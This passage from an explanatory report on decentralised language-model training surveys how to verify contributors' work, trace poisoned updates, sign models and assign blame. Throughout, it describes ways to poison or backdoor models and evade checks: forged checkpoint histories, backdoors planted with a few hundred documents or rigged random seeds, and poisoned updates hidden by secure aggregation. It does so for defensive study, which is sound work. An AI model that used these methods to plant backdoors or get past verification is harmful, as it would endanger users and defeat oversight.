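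TOPLOC's fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but a separate check is needed to establish that the model chose the words. Ong and colleagues explain that a provider could write the text with a small model, then run the large model over it and submit genuine fingerprints. By the same reasoning, a person could write a poisoned answer by hand. INTELLECT-2's validators also checked the sampling and the data. Slight changes from fine-tuning are also hard for TOPLOC to detect, so a contributor might get away with using a subtly altered copy of the model.

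### Repeating the calculation

Training differs from answering questions because each step depends on the one before. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier then repeats only some stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved checkpoints. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the verifier picks the stretches where the parameters changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them in small steps.

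Rerunning only the training steps with the largest changes takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it assumes that forged steps will be among them. A forger can exploit that assumption by inventing a history of small changes. In 2023, Fang and colleagues published practical attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. A plausible series of checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that anybody did the training.

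*Verde*, from the company Gensyn, uses a method called refereed delegation, which gives a much stronger guarantee. At least two trainers do the same job. If they report the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, a referee finds the first point where the trainers disagree and repeats only that part of the work. The referee can be the client's own modest computer.

Suppose Ana and Ben each train a model for 1,024 steps, and one of them cheats at step 700. After each step they can calculate a hash of the model, a short code that changes completely if any number in the model changes. They agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee asks both for the hash halfway through, and keeps halving the interval:

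| Question | Hash after step | Result | Steps that could contain the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

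Ten questions are enough because each one halves the number of steps in dispute, and 1,024 halved ten times is one. Because hashes are short, Verde saves time by requesting up to about a hundred at once. With 32 at a time, this dispute would take two rounds. The trainers don't have to store a checkpoint for every step. If they keep 20 and recreate the others when needed, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

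A small referee still can't recompute a whole step of a large model. Ana and Ben therefore each list every operation in step 700, such as multiplying two matrices, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the entries name different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model. If the inputs differ, it traces them back to the agreed checkpoint or an earlier operation. If only the outputs differ, it runs that one operation itself to find out who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

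All of this requires honest trainers to get exactly the same numbers, and ordinary graphics cards don't. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different cards add the same numbers in different orders. One such difference would change every later hash, and the referee would convict whichever honest trainer had a different card from its own. Allowing small differences would be risky, because they can grow over thousands of steps and a cheat could hide among them.

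Gensyn's solution, a library called RepOps, makes every card do the additions that matter in the same order. It increased the training time of a billion-parameter Llama model by 67 per cent on one kind of card and by 374 per cent on a weaker one. Because two trainers have to do the job, their combined training time is between 3.3 and 9.5 times that of a normal run. At the time of the paper, RepOps worked only for programs on a single card, with 32-bit numbers. Exactness adds less overhead when the hardware is identical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model on eight H100 chips. However, strangers in a permissionless run own many different cards.

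The guarantee holds if at least one trainer is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. But if all the trainers collude and send the same false result, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. Arun and colleagues point out that trainers who rent machines in the same data centre could also share a fault.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets others check the work without a second trainer repeating it. The contributor first publishes commitments (similar to hashes) to the data and the starting weights, so that it can't change them later. After training, it produces a proof that the result follows from that data and those weights. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else, so a hospital could prove that it trained correctly on patient records without showing them to anyone.

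Many of these systems turn the calculation into polynomials and test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If a verifier tests one point chosen at random from $N$ possibilities, a false polynomial passes with probability at most $d/N$. With a degree of 3 and about two billion points, that is at most about one in 700 million. The contributor has the harder task of turning every multiplication and rounding step into polynomials.

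In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at 10,000 times the original calculation or more. That overhead has since fallen sharply for text generation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all the work of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation took. *Sable* also covers the random choice of each token, using a seed that the contributor did not pick, and would therefore catch the handwritten answer that TOPLOC's fingerprints let through. However, it has to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions.

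Training is harder to prove, because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the parameter updates, over many steps. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre's team reports about 250 seconds per step for the largest model, which would take 29 days for 10,000 steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step with a rank-8 adapter, or about two days for 10,000 steps. A laptop can then check the combined proof in less than a fifth of a second.

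Nobody has produced a proof of the complete pretraining of a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one estimate that the proof would cost 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or 500 billion dollars for a million-dollar run. They propose a cheaper design, in which an auditor picks steps at random, the trainer repeats and proves only those, and devices on the cluster's network provide independent evidence that the training happened. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. The design still has thirteen open problems, and the team expects a working prototype to take about three years. It also doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, so it would not help a project like Covenant-72B.

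*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves what score those weights achieve. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't show how the model acquired its behaviour, but the auditor could choose questions about safety. Like any test, this one could still miss rare failures and unknown triggers.

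A proof of training also has to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser's team showed that, for some simple models, a trainer can hide a backdoor by rigging those numbers while following every other instruction.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of the software they run, a procedure called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and as the machine starts up, the chip records a hash of each program before it loads. When a coordinator requests the hashes, the chip signs them along with a fresh random number from the coordinator, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The coordinator checks the signature with the manufacturer and the hashes against those of the approved software. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a scheme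 in June 2025 in which a server releases its encryption keys only to machines that pass a check like this.

The chip still trains at close to its normal speed, and most of the overhead comes from encrypting the data that moves in and out. The overhead therefore depends on how much data the job moves, but it is tiny compared with that of a cryptographic proof. The contributor needs the right hardware, however. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the scheme he considers depends on particular graphics cards and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

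A coordinator who relies on attestation has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the contributor. Song says this means trusting the vendor's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see dependence on a handful of companies as a problem for an international agreement. Researchers have also published physical attacks that break the protections of several makers' trusted hardware. Nvidia's guide for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee, as noze reports. That exclusion may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but in a permissionless run the contributor being checked has physical access to the hardware.

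### Declared data can still be harmful

Most of these methods start from a declared dataset. Proof of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced in 2023, tests whether the trainer used it. The trainer hands over checkpoints from the run, and the verifier looks for signs that each checkpoint had memorised the data it had just trained on. If the log records training on Ana's 1,000 documents on Tuesday, Tuesday's checkpoint should predict those documents better than similar ones it had never trained on.

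Arun and colleagues class this method with proof-of-learning, as a quick check without a rigorous guarantee. Finding traces of the declared documents also doesn't show that the contributor used no others. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A verifier who didn't know about such documents wouldn't know what text to test for.

A full cryptographic proof would close that gap, because extra documents would change the result. It could also let outsiders query private data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that a model came from a committed dataset and then answers an auditor's queries with further proofs. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents mention charcoal and living rooms, but would have to think of that question first.

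Even if these checks worked perfectly and added no overhead, they would prove only that each contributor ran the approved code on exactly the data it declared. The charcoal company would pass every check if it declared its stories about indoor barbecues, and the assistant could still tell the family to light the grill indoors.

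## Recording contributions and tracing behaviour back to them

If the assistant does tell the family to light the grill indoors, an investigator has to trace that answer back to the people behind it, which is possible only if somebody kept records during training. With good records, the investigator can see who sent what. Working out whose contribution caused the advice is harder and takes more than records, as does removing that contribution's effects from the model.

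### Signed files

A project can publish hashes of its datasets, checkpoints and final weights, so anyone can check later whether a file has changed. The publisher adds a digital signature to show who published the file, because a hash doesn't show that.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher lists every file in the model, such as the weights, settings and tokenizer, with its hash, and signs the whole list once. The user's software recalculates the hashes, and the check fails if any file differs. A publisher can sign with a company certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account.

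*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains what such signatures can prove. A publisher might sign a statement of the model's hash, the data and process that produced it, or its score on a test. Each statement has the form "as attested by identity A". A valid signature proves that A made the statement, but not that the statement is true. People who catch A lying can then stop trusting A.

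CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but claims in the same paper that it makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is hard to believe, because a signature proves which company released the model and so would help the family's lawyer at least as much as the company's.

### What publishers record in 2026

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically at upload, using the uploader's account identity, and recording each signature in a public log. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), this lets users tell a model uploaded from Meta's account from one uploaded by an impostor. But a signature made at upload can't show that the file is unchanged since training. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter the model before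 it is uploaded, and recommends signing as early as possible.

People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies, which a signature on the original weights doesn't cover. An outsider could check a copy by repeating the quantisation and comparing the files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained weights recorded the compiler and processor settings an outsider would need to reproduce its files exactly, and the format has no field for them. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so the copies were mostly checkable in principle.

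A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea back to manufacturing. An AI bill of materials also lists things like datasets, base models and known limitations. The two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes their adoption as limited.

Automatic tools can compile these lists from the information an uploader has provided. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) did this for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73 per cent of the lists gave a licence, 39 per cent named a dataset, and 10 per cent included an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions had any real content. Some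 fields, such as intended use, were empty in every list, so the tool may have missed information that some uploaders provided.

Less popular models probably have worse records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models on the same site listed their training datasets in the metadata, and just under 30 per cent listed a base model.

### Following one bad update

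Suppose Ana joins a permissionless run under the account name peer-31. In round 4,000 she trains on stories about indoor barbecues and sends in the result. The coordinator averages her update with 16 others, and later fine-tunes and publishes the model. A firm quantises the weights and builds the household assistant on them. After the accident, an investigator would need all of these links:

| From | To | Record that connects them |
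|---|---|---|
| The dangerous answer | The firm's model file | A log of the file, settings and prompts in use that day |
| The firm's file | The published weights | A record of the quantisation, exact enough to repeat |
| The published weights | The shared run | Signed hashes of the checkpoints, code and fine-tuning data |
| Round 4,000 | Ana's update | Copies of all 17 updates, and the weight each one received |
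| Ana's update | peer-31 | A signature made with that account's key |
| peer-31 | Ana | An identity check, a payment or a contract |
| Ana's update | The barbecue stories | A hash of her data, and somebody who still has the data |

One missing record can prevent investigators from tracing a model's behaviour back to a contributor. A publisher's signature on the finished model supplies almost none of the records they need. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that single signatures don't suit models with many contributors, and notes that each conversion or fine-tune needs new hashes and a new signature.

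Storage is also a problem. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a copy of an update is genuine, but can't recreate the update from it, so someone has to store the full update. A single update to Covenant-72B contained about 1.1 billion numbers.

The coordinator might also want to alter its records after an accident. A public ledger makes that difficult, because many parties hold copies and each new entry includes a hash of earlier ones. Some shared runs already use one for coordination. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how Psyche runs on the Solana blockchain. A ledger can establish that peer-31 submitted a certain hash at a certain time, but it also preserves false entries, and it identifies contributors only by their keys. Lidin and colleagues, who ran their trial on Bittensor's ledger, stress that they had no control over who registered.

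### Who is behind an account?

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis's database links each account to its machines and the stages they worked on. But barring an account is effective only if a new one is hard to get. If accounts are free, Ana can open fifty of them, and if a coordinator bars one, she will soon return using another.

The coordinator can make each identity expensive by requiring a deposit, which the contributor loses if caught cheating. If an attack needs $m$ accounts, each with a deposit $D$, and the attacker expects to lose the deposits with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $pmD$. With deposits of $10,000, an attacker who takes nine of the 17 places in a round puts $90,000 at risk, and loses $45,000 on average if there is an even chance of getting caught. That would deter a prankster, but it might not deter a charcoal company that hopes to earn millions.

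Deposits also have to stay locked for a long time, because a backdoor may go unnoticed for months after the run. This excludes honest people who can't spare the money. And somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit. SENTINEL, for example, sometimes flagged honest machines, and their owners would have good reason to complain if they lost their deposits.

Verifying identity with documents such as a passport or company registration is the strongest of these protections against Sybil identities, and the only one that provides the family with a name. Ana could still recruit friends or set up shell companies, but getting fifty of either would take a lot of work. But the coordinator then holds everyone's documents, and people who need anonymity stay away.

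As a compromise, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures with "controlled linkability". A contributor proves that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, but anyone can see if the same member has signed twice in one round. Somebody still has to check that nobody joined the group twice. Some group-signature schemes also let a trusted authority unmask a signer, so a court could identify one member while the others stayed anonymous.

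### How secure aggregation hides the culprit

An update can reveal private data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a phone keyboard whose model has some parameters that change only if the user typed a particular word. Anyone who sees the update can tell which of those words the user typed. Secure aggregation gives the coordinator only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs.

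Each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it and the other subtracts it. If contributor $u$ has the update $x_u$, it sends

$$y_u=x_u+\sum_{v\neq u}p_{u,v}\pmod R,\qquad p_{u,v}=-p_{v,u}\pmod R$$

Here $p_{u,v}$ is the mask that $u$ shares with $v$, and "mod $R$" means the numbers wrap around at $R$, like the hours on a clock. Suppose $R$ is 100, and the masks are 37 for Ana and Ben, 81 for Ana and Chloe, and 54 for Ben and Chloe.

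| | Real update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | +37 +81 | 24 |
| Ben | 3 | −37 +54 | 20 |
| Chloe | 1 | −81 −54 | 66 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 110, which wraps to 10 |

The total is right, and the coordinator can learn nothing about Ana's 6 from the 24, because any other number could also have become 24 with some pair of masks.

Now suppose Ana sends a poisoned 46 instead of 6. Her masked number becomes 64 and the total becomes 50. The coordinator can see that 50 is suspiciously high, but the total would also be 50 if Ben had sent 43 or Chloe 41. The masked numbers look random whoever is to blame. As *SAFELearning* (2021) points out, a malicious contributor can therefore submit any parameters it likes. A signed, permanent record of the masked numbers wouldn't help, because it would prove only that Ana sent 64.

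The full method must also handle phones that lose their connection. If Chloe disappears, her masks no longer cancel, so each contributor gives the others encrypted pieces of its secrets in advance, and a large enough group can reconstruct the missing masks. But if Chloe's message was only late, reconstructing her masks would expose her update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have everyone add a second, personal mask. The others will help remove a contributor's shared masks or the personal one, but never both. The method still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. With about a thousand users and a million parameters, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without masking.

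Masking every pair of contributors becomes slow in large groups, since 1,000 contributors make 499,500 pairs. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing missing masks as the main bottleneck. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version in which each contributor shares masks with only a few neighbours reduces the server's communication and checking from the order of $N^2$ to $N\log N$ for $N$ contributors.

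### Proofs about hidden updates

Most robust aggregation rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Such rules can run on encrypted updates, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes too much computation to be practical. It proposes a method that needs less computation, in which each contributor attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit. With a limit of 10 in the example, Ana's 46 would be rejected, though she could still send 9.

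Lycklama and colleagues tested limits like this on image classifiers. Without a limit, a single malicious contributor among 30 could teach a model to read a 7 as a 1 in one round, by making its update 30 times larger. Limiting the length of updates stopped this. A suitable limit also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy. But it was of limited use when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as the European way of writing a 7, because few honest updates counteract the attacker's there. The same weakness probably applies to questions about heating a flat with charcoal.

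Proofs add a lot of computation. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that excludes contributors with invalid proofs and still adds up the remaining updates. It needs three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system with the same guarantee. On a laptop chip, each contributor's computation took about 1.1 seconds for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000. The paper leaves large language models out of scope, but if the time kept growing in proportion, a full update of 72 billion numbers would take the same chip about two years.

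Other proofs detect interference with the masking itself. In *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), each contributor proves that its masks match those of its partners, so the coordinator can identify anyone who spoils the total with a false mask. These proofs do not show whether a correctly masked update is poisoned.

A project could go further by having contributors sign a commitment to each hidden update and keep the original. After an accident, an investigator could demand the originals and check them against the commitments. Contributors would lose their privacy only then. Ana might reply that her disk had failed, and the missing file would not prove her guilt.

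### Estimating influence

Even with complete records and all 17 updates, the investigator doesn't know that Ana's caused the advice. The direct test is to train the model again without her and ask it the same question, but few investigators could afford that. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If $f$ measures the behaviour, for example the log-probability of the charcoal answer, then removing the training example $z$ changes it by about

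$$\Delta f\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model and $n$ is the number of examples. The last term is the gradient of the loss on $z$, which describes how $z$ pulls on the parameters. $H$ is the curvature of the whole training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The first gradient converts the change in parameters into a change in behaviour.

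Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its loss on each example $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. Ana's example is 6, Ben's is 1 and Chloe's is 2, so the best parameter is their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and Ana's gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing her example would move the parameter by −1, to 2. The true value is 1.5, the average of the other two examples. The estimate is poor because her example is a third of the data, and it would be much closer if hers were one example in a thousand.

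For a language model, $H$ would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has minimised the loss, but training usually stops before then. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the larger models, the most influential passages were often related to the answer in meaning rather than in wording.

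Researchers disagree about how accurate such estimates are. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of text. Their method was better than an ordinary text search at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but the text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The page stating that charcoal is safe indoors may therefore not be the one that caused the model to produce that claim.

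OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to search trillions of training tokens for exact matches to text in a model's answer. The matches give an investigator a place to start, but they don't show that a passage caused the answer. A model can also give bad advice in wording that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Dividing a joint effect

Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes, one at a time, so they can mislead when a behaviour depends on a combination, as in Clarke's experiment with poisoned and clean lists. If Ana supplied the poisoned lists and Ben the clean ones, removing either dataset would cut the rate of German answers from 72 per cent to zero. By that test, Ana and Ben are each responsible for 72 percentage points, which adds up to 144 points for an effect of 72.

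The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids counting twice. Let $v(S)$ be the strength of the behaviour when only the contributors in group $S$ take part. The share of contributor $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The contributors join one by one in a random order, and contributor $i$ gets the average change that occurs when it joins. If Ana joins first, nothing changes until Ben joins, so Ben gets all 72 points; if Ben joins first, Ana gets them. Each therefore gets an average of 36 points.

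This equal split is a convention. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, one of which is that contributors with the same effect get the same share. Without that condition, Ana could get 60 points and Ben 12, and the shares would still add up to 72. The experimental results don't determine which division is right. They also don't show who meant harm, so a court shouldn't treat 36 points as half of the guilt.

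The exact calculation requires a trained model for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and 70 form more than a billion trillion. Practical methods sample some of the groups or estimate their results from the stored updates, which reintroduces estimation error.

### Tracing poison to a contributor

Tracing a deliberate attack can be easier, because poisoned examples tend to cause errors as a group. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) started from one wrong answer by an image or malware classifier. They repeatedly grouped the training examples and discarded groups that the error didn't depend on, until only suspected poison was left. Over 98 per cent of the remaining examples were poisoned, and they included nearly 97 per cent of all the poisoned examples.

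For federated learning, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) proposed FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The server keeps the contributors' updates from selected training rounds. After the model gives a wrong answer, the server estimates how much each contributor pushed the model towards that answer, and looks for a group whose estimates differ from the rest. The method traced several kinds of attack in tests on classifiers. It can't work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

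These results are encouraging for classifiers, where only one wrong label needs explaining. An assistant's advice is a long series of tokens, and *ProToken* is an early attempt to trace such a series back to contributors. A method that searches for a guilty group will also work poorly if thirty honest contributors each supplied a few camping stories. If Ana used ten accounts, even a perfect method would return ten account names without showing that they all belonged to her.

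### Taking a contribution out

After finding the bad update, the coordinator's cleanest repair is to go back to the checkpoint before it and continue without Ana. If the update came in round 4,000 and she sent nothing earlier, this certainly removes its effect, but in a run of 20,000 rounds it also discards four-fifths of the training. Starting again without any of Ana's updates takes as much compute as the original run, and in a permissionless run the coordinator would have to persuade everyone else to come back.

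Subtracting a contributor's update doesn't undo its effect, because later contributors trained on a model that already contained it. Suppose a parameter is at 2.0, where the honest contributors want it, and Ana moves it to 3.0. In the next round they pull it halfway back, to 2.5. Subtracting Ana's 1.0 then gives 1.5, but the parameter would have stayed at 2.0 if she had never joined.

Projects can plan ahead for removals. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) divides the data among several separate models that vote on each answer, so that only the model trained on the unwanted data needs retraining. This method was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on one dataset and 2.5 times as fast on another. Like the certified ensembles, it can lose accuracy. FedEraser (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) stores every contributor's past updates. To remove a contributor, it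 uses a little new training to correct the other contributors' updates, which was about four times as fast as retraining. Both methods need records that tie data or updates to their contributors, and FedEraser can't be combined with ordinary secure aggregation.

Other methods, usually called unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They need much less computing, but the evidence that they remove the effects of poisoned data is poor. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested a range of them on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, and the methods failed to remove those effects even with a fairly generous amount of computing.

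Unlearned material can also come back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so the information was evidently still in the weights.

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes return without any retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove at full precision, and 83 per cent after their weights were rounded to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly undid it. These experiments tested knowledge rather than backdoors or bad advice. Still, the firm behind the household assistant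 uses quantised weights, so it should repeat its safety tests on the file it installs rather than rely on the coordinator's tests of the original.

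## Moral responsibility and the power to correct a shared model

Perfect records would let an investigator name everyone who helped train the household assistant. Most of them would have done nothing wrong, so the investigator would still have to work out who deserves blame for the charcoal advice. Whoever deserves it may also be unable to stop the model from repeating the advice.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

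Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He thought that blaming the person at the top, or blaming everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by two tests, which he restated in *Designing Responsibility* (2017):

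- Causation: the outcome would not have happened without what the person did or failed to do.
- Volition: the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, explains that she considers people blameworthy if they caused a harm and were at fault. When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who caused a harm, because the people closest to an accident are often not the ones who made the important decisions. Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: treating errors as "bugs" that nobody could have avoided, blaming the computer itself, and selling software on terms that deny all liability. The 2022 paper adds that developers now build on models that many people made.

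In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes cases in which nobody meets the conditions for blame, unlike the problem of many hands, where there may be a culprit who is hard to find. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. He imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, because it could not have predicted this.

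The gap is widest for machines that keep learning while people use them. The household assistant, by contrast, runs on fixed weights, so the firm that sells it can test the same file its customers will use. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers. That concession narrows the gap considerably, because someone decided to release a model whose answers were not fully predictable, even if nobody could have foreseen the charcoal answer.

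### A contributor, a coordinator and a firm

Suppose a run uses 17 updates in each of 600 rounds, so one update is about a ten-thousandth of the total. Chloe sent one update in good faith, and her data included a few camping stories. The table applies the conditions for blame to her, to the coordinator who wrote the rules, and to the firm that built the assistant on the published weights.

| | Causation | Knowledge | Control |
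|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | Perhaps, as one of many | Had no reason to expect the advice | Could only have stayed away |
| Coordinator | Chose the text, the rules and the release | Could expect this kind of failure, though not this answer | Could have tested more, changed the fine-tuning or delayed the release |
| Firm | Put the model in the family's home | Knew that people would ask about heating, but not how the training went | Could have tested, filtered or chosen another model |

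Chloe can say that the model would have given the same advice without her. But if thirty contributors had camping stories and any twenty would have been enough, all thirty can say the same, and nobody would count as a cause. In such cases, Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient cause. If ten of the others had not contributed, Chloe's stories would have been necessary, so she is one of the causes. She is still not to blame, because she had no reason to expect the result.

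Ana and Chloe each contributed one ten-thousandth of the updates, but if Ana poisoned hers on purpose, she knew what she was doing and could have chosen not to. A contributor's share of the updates is therefore a poor measure of blame. Ana's guilt also doesn't reduce anyone else's. If the coordinator skipped an obvious safety test, that was just as careless whether or not a saboteur took advantage of it.

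The coordinator doesn't know who will use the model, and the firm doesn't know what went into it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't make a general-purpose model's intended use clear could be at least partly to blame for later harm. If the coordinator had warned that nobody had tested the model on household safety, some responsibility would have shifted to the firm.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

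Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people and organisations are responsible for what they control. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls nearly everything, but publishing the weights divides that control. The developer decides how to train the model and whether to release it, the host decides which files to check, and the company that builds a product decides what the model may do without a person's approval. Buytaert would hold each responsible for its own decisions. If somebody runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, he blames the site's owner, but he holds the Drupal project responsible for how it handles reported security holes.

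This view seems to reward people for giving up control. A coordinator could delete the updates, publish the weights, dissolve itself and then point out that it controls nothing. But it controlled each of those steps when it took them. Buytaert himself accepts that the decision to publish the weights may be the last chance to control a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. An investigator should therefore ask what each party controlled before it gave that control away.

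Another view places responsibility on whoever sets up a process with foreseeable risks. Thompson argues that if a kind of mistake was likely, an executive can't plead ignorance because nobody could have predicted the particular one that occurred. In a shared run, this standard applies most clearly to the coordinator. However, everybody can foresee that language models will sometimes give dangerous advice, so foresight alone would make the most careful coordinator as guilty as the most careless. Developers could also use foresight as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine developers who expect their skin cancer detector to be right 94 per cent of the time, and can then call any individual mistake expected.

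We can resolve this problem by judging whether the coordinator took reasonable precautions. What counts as reasonable will change over time because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, failing to prevent a bug can become negligent once better tools make it avoidable. For example, a coordinator who tests datasets only separately has less excuse now that Clarke's team has published its result on mixtures.

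Some philosophers would hold the whole group responsible as an agent. This has some appeal because, as Thompson notes, the harm done by an organisation can be greater than the sum of its members' individual faults. An organisation is also more likely than its members to have the money to pay compensation and the power to reform. But if only the group is responsible, Chloe and Ana are either equally guilty or equally innocent. The strangers in a permissionless run may not be a group in any useful sense if they have no common fund and no way to make decisions together.

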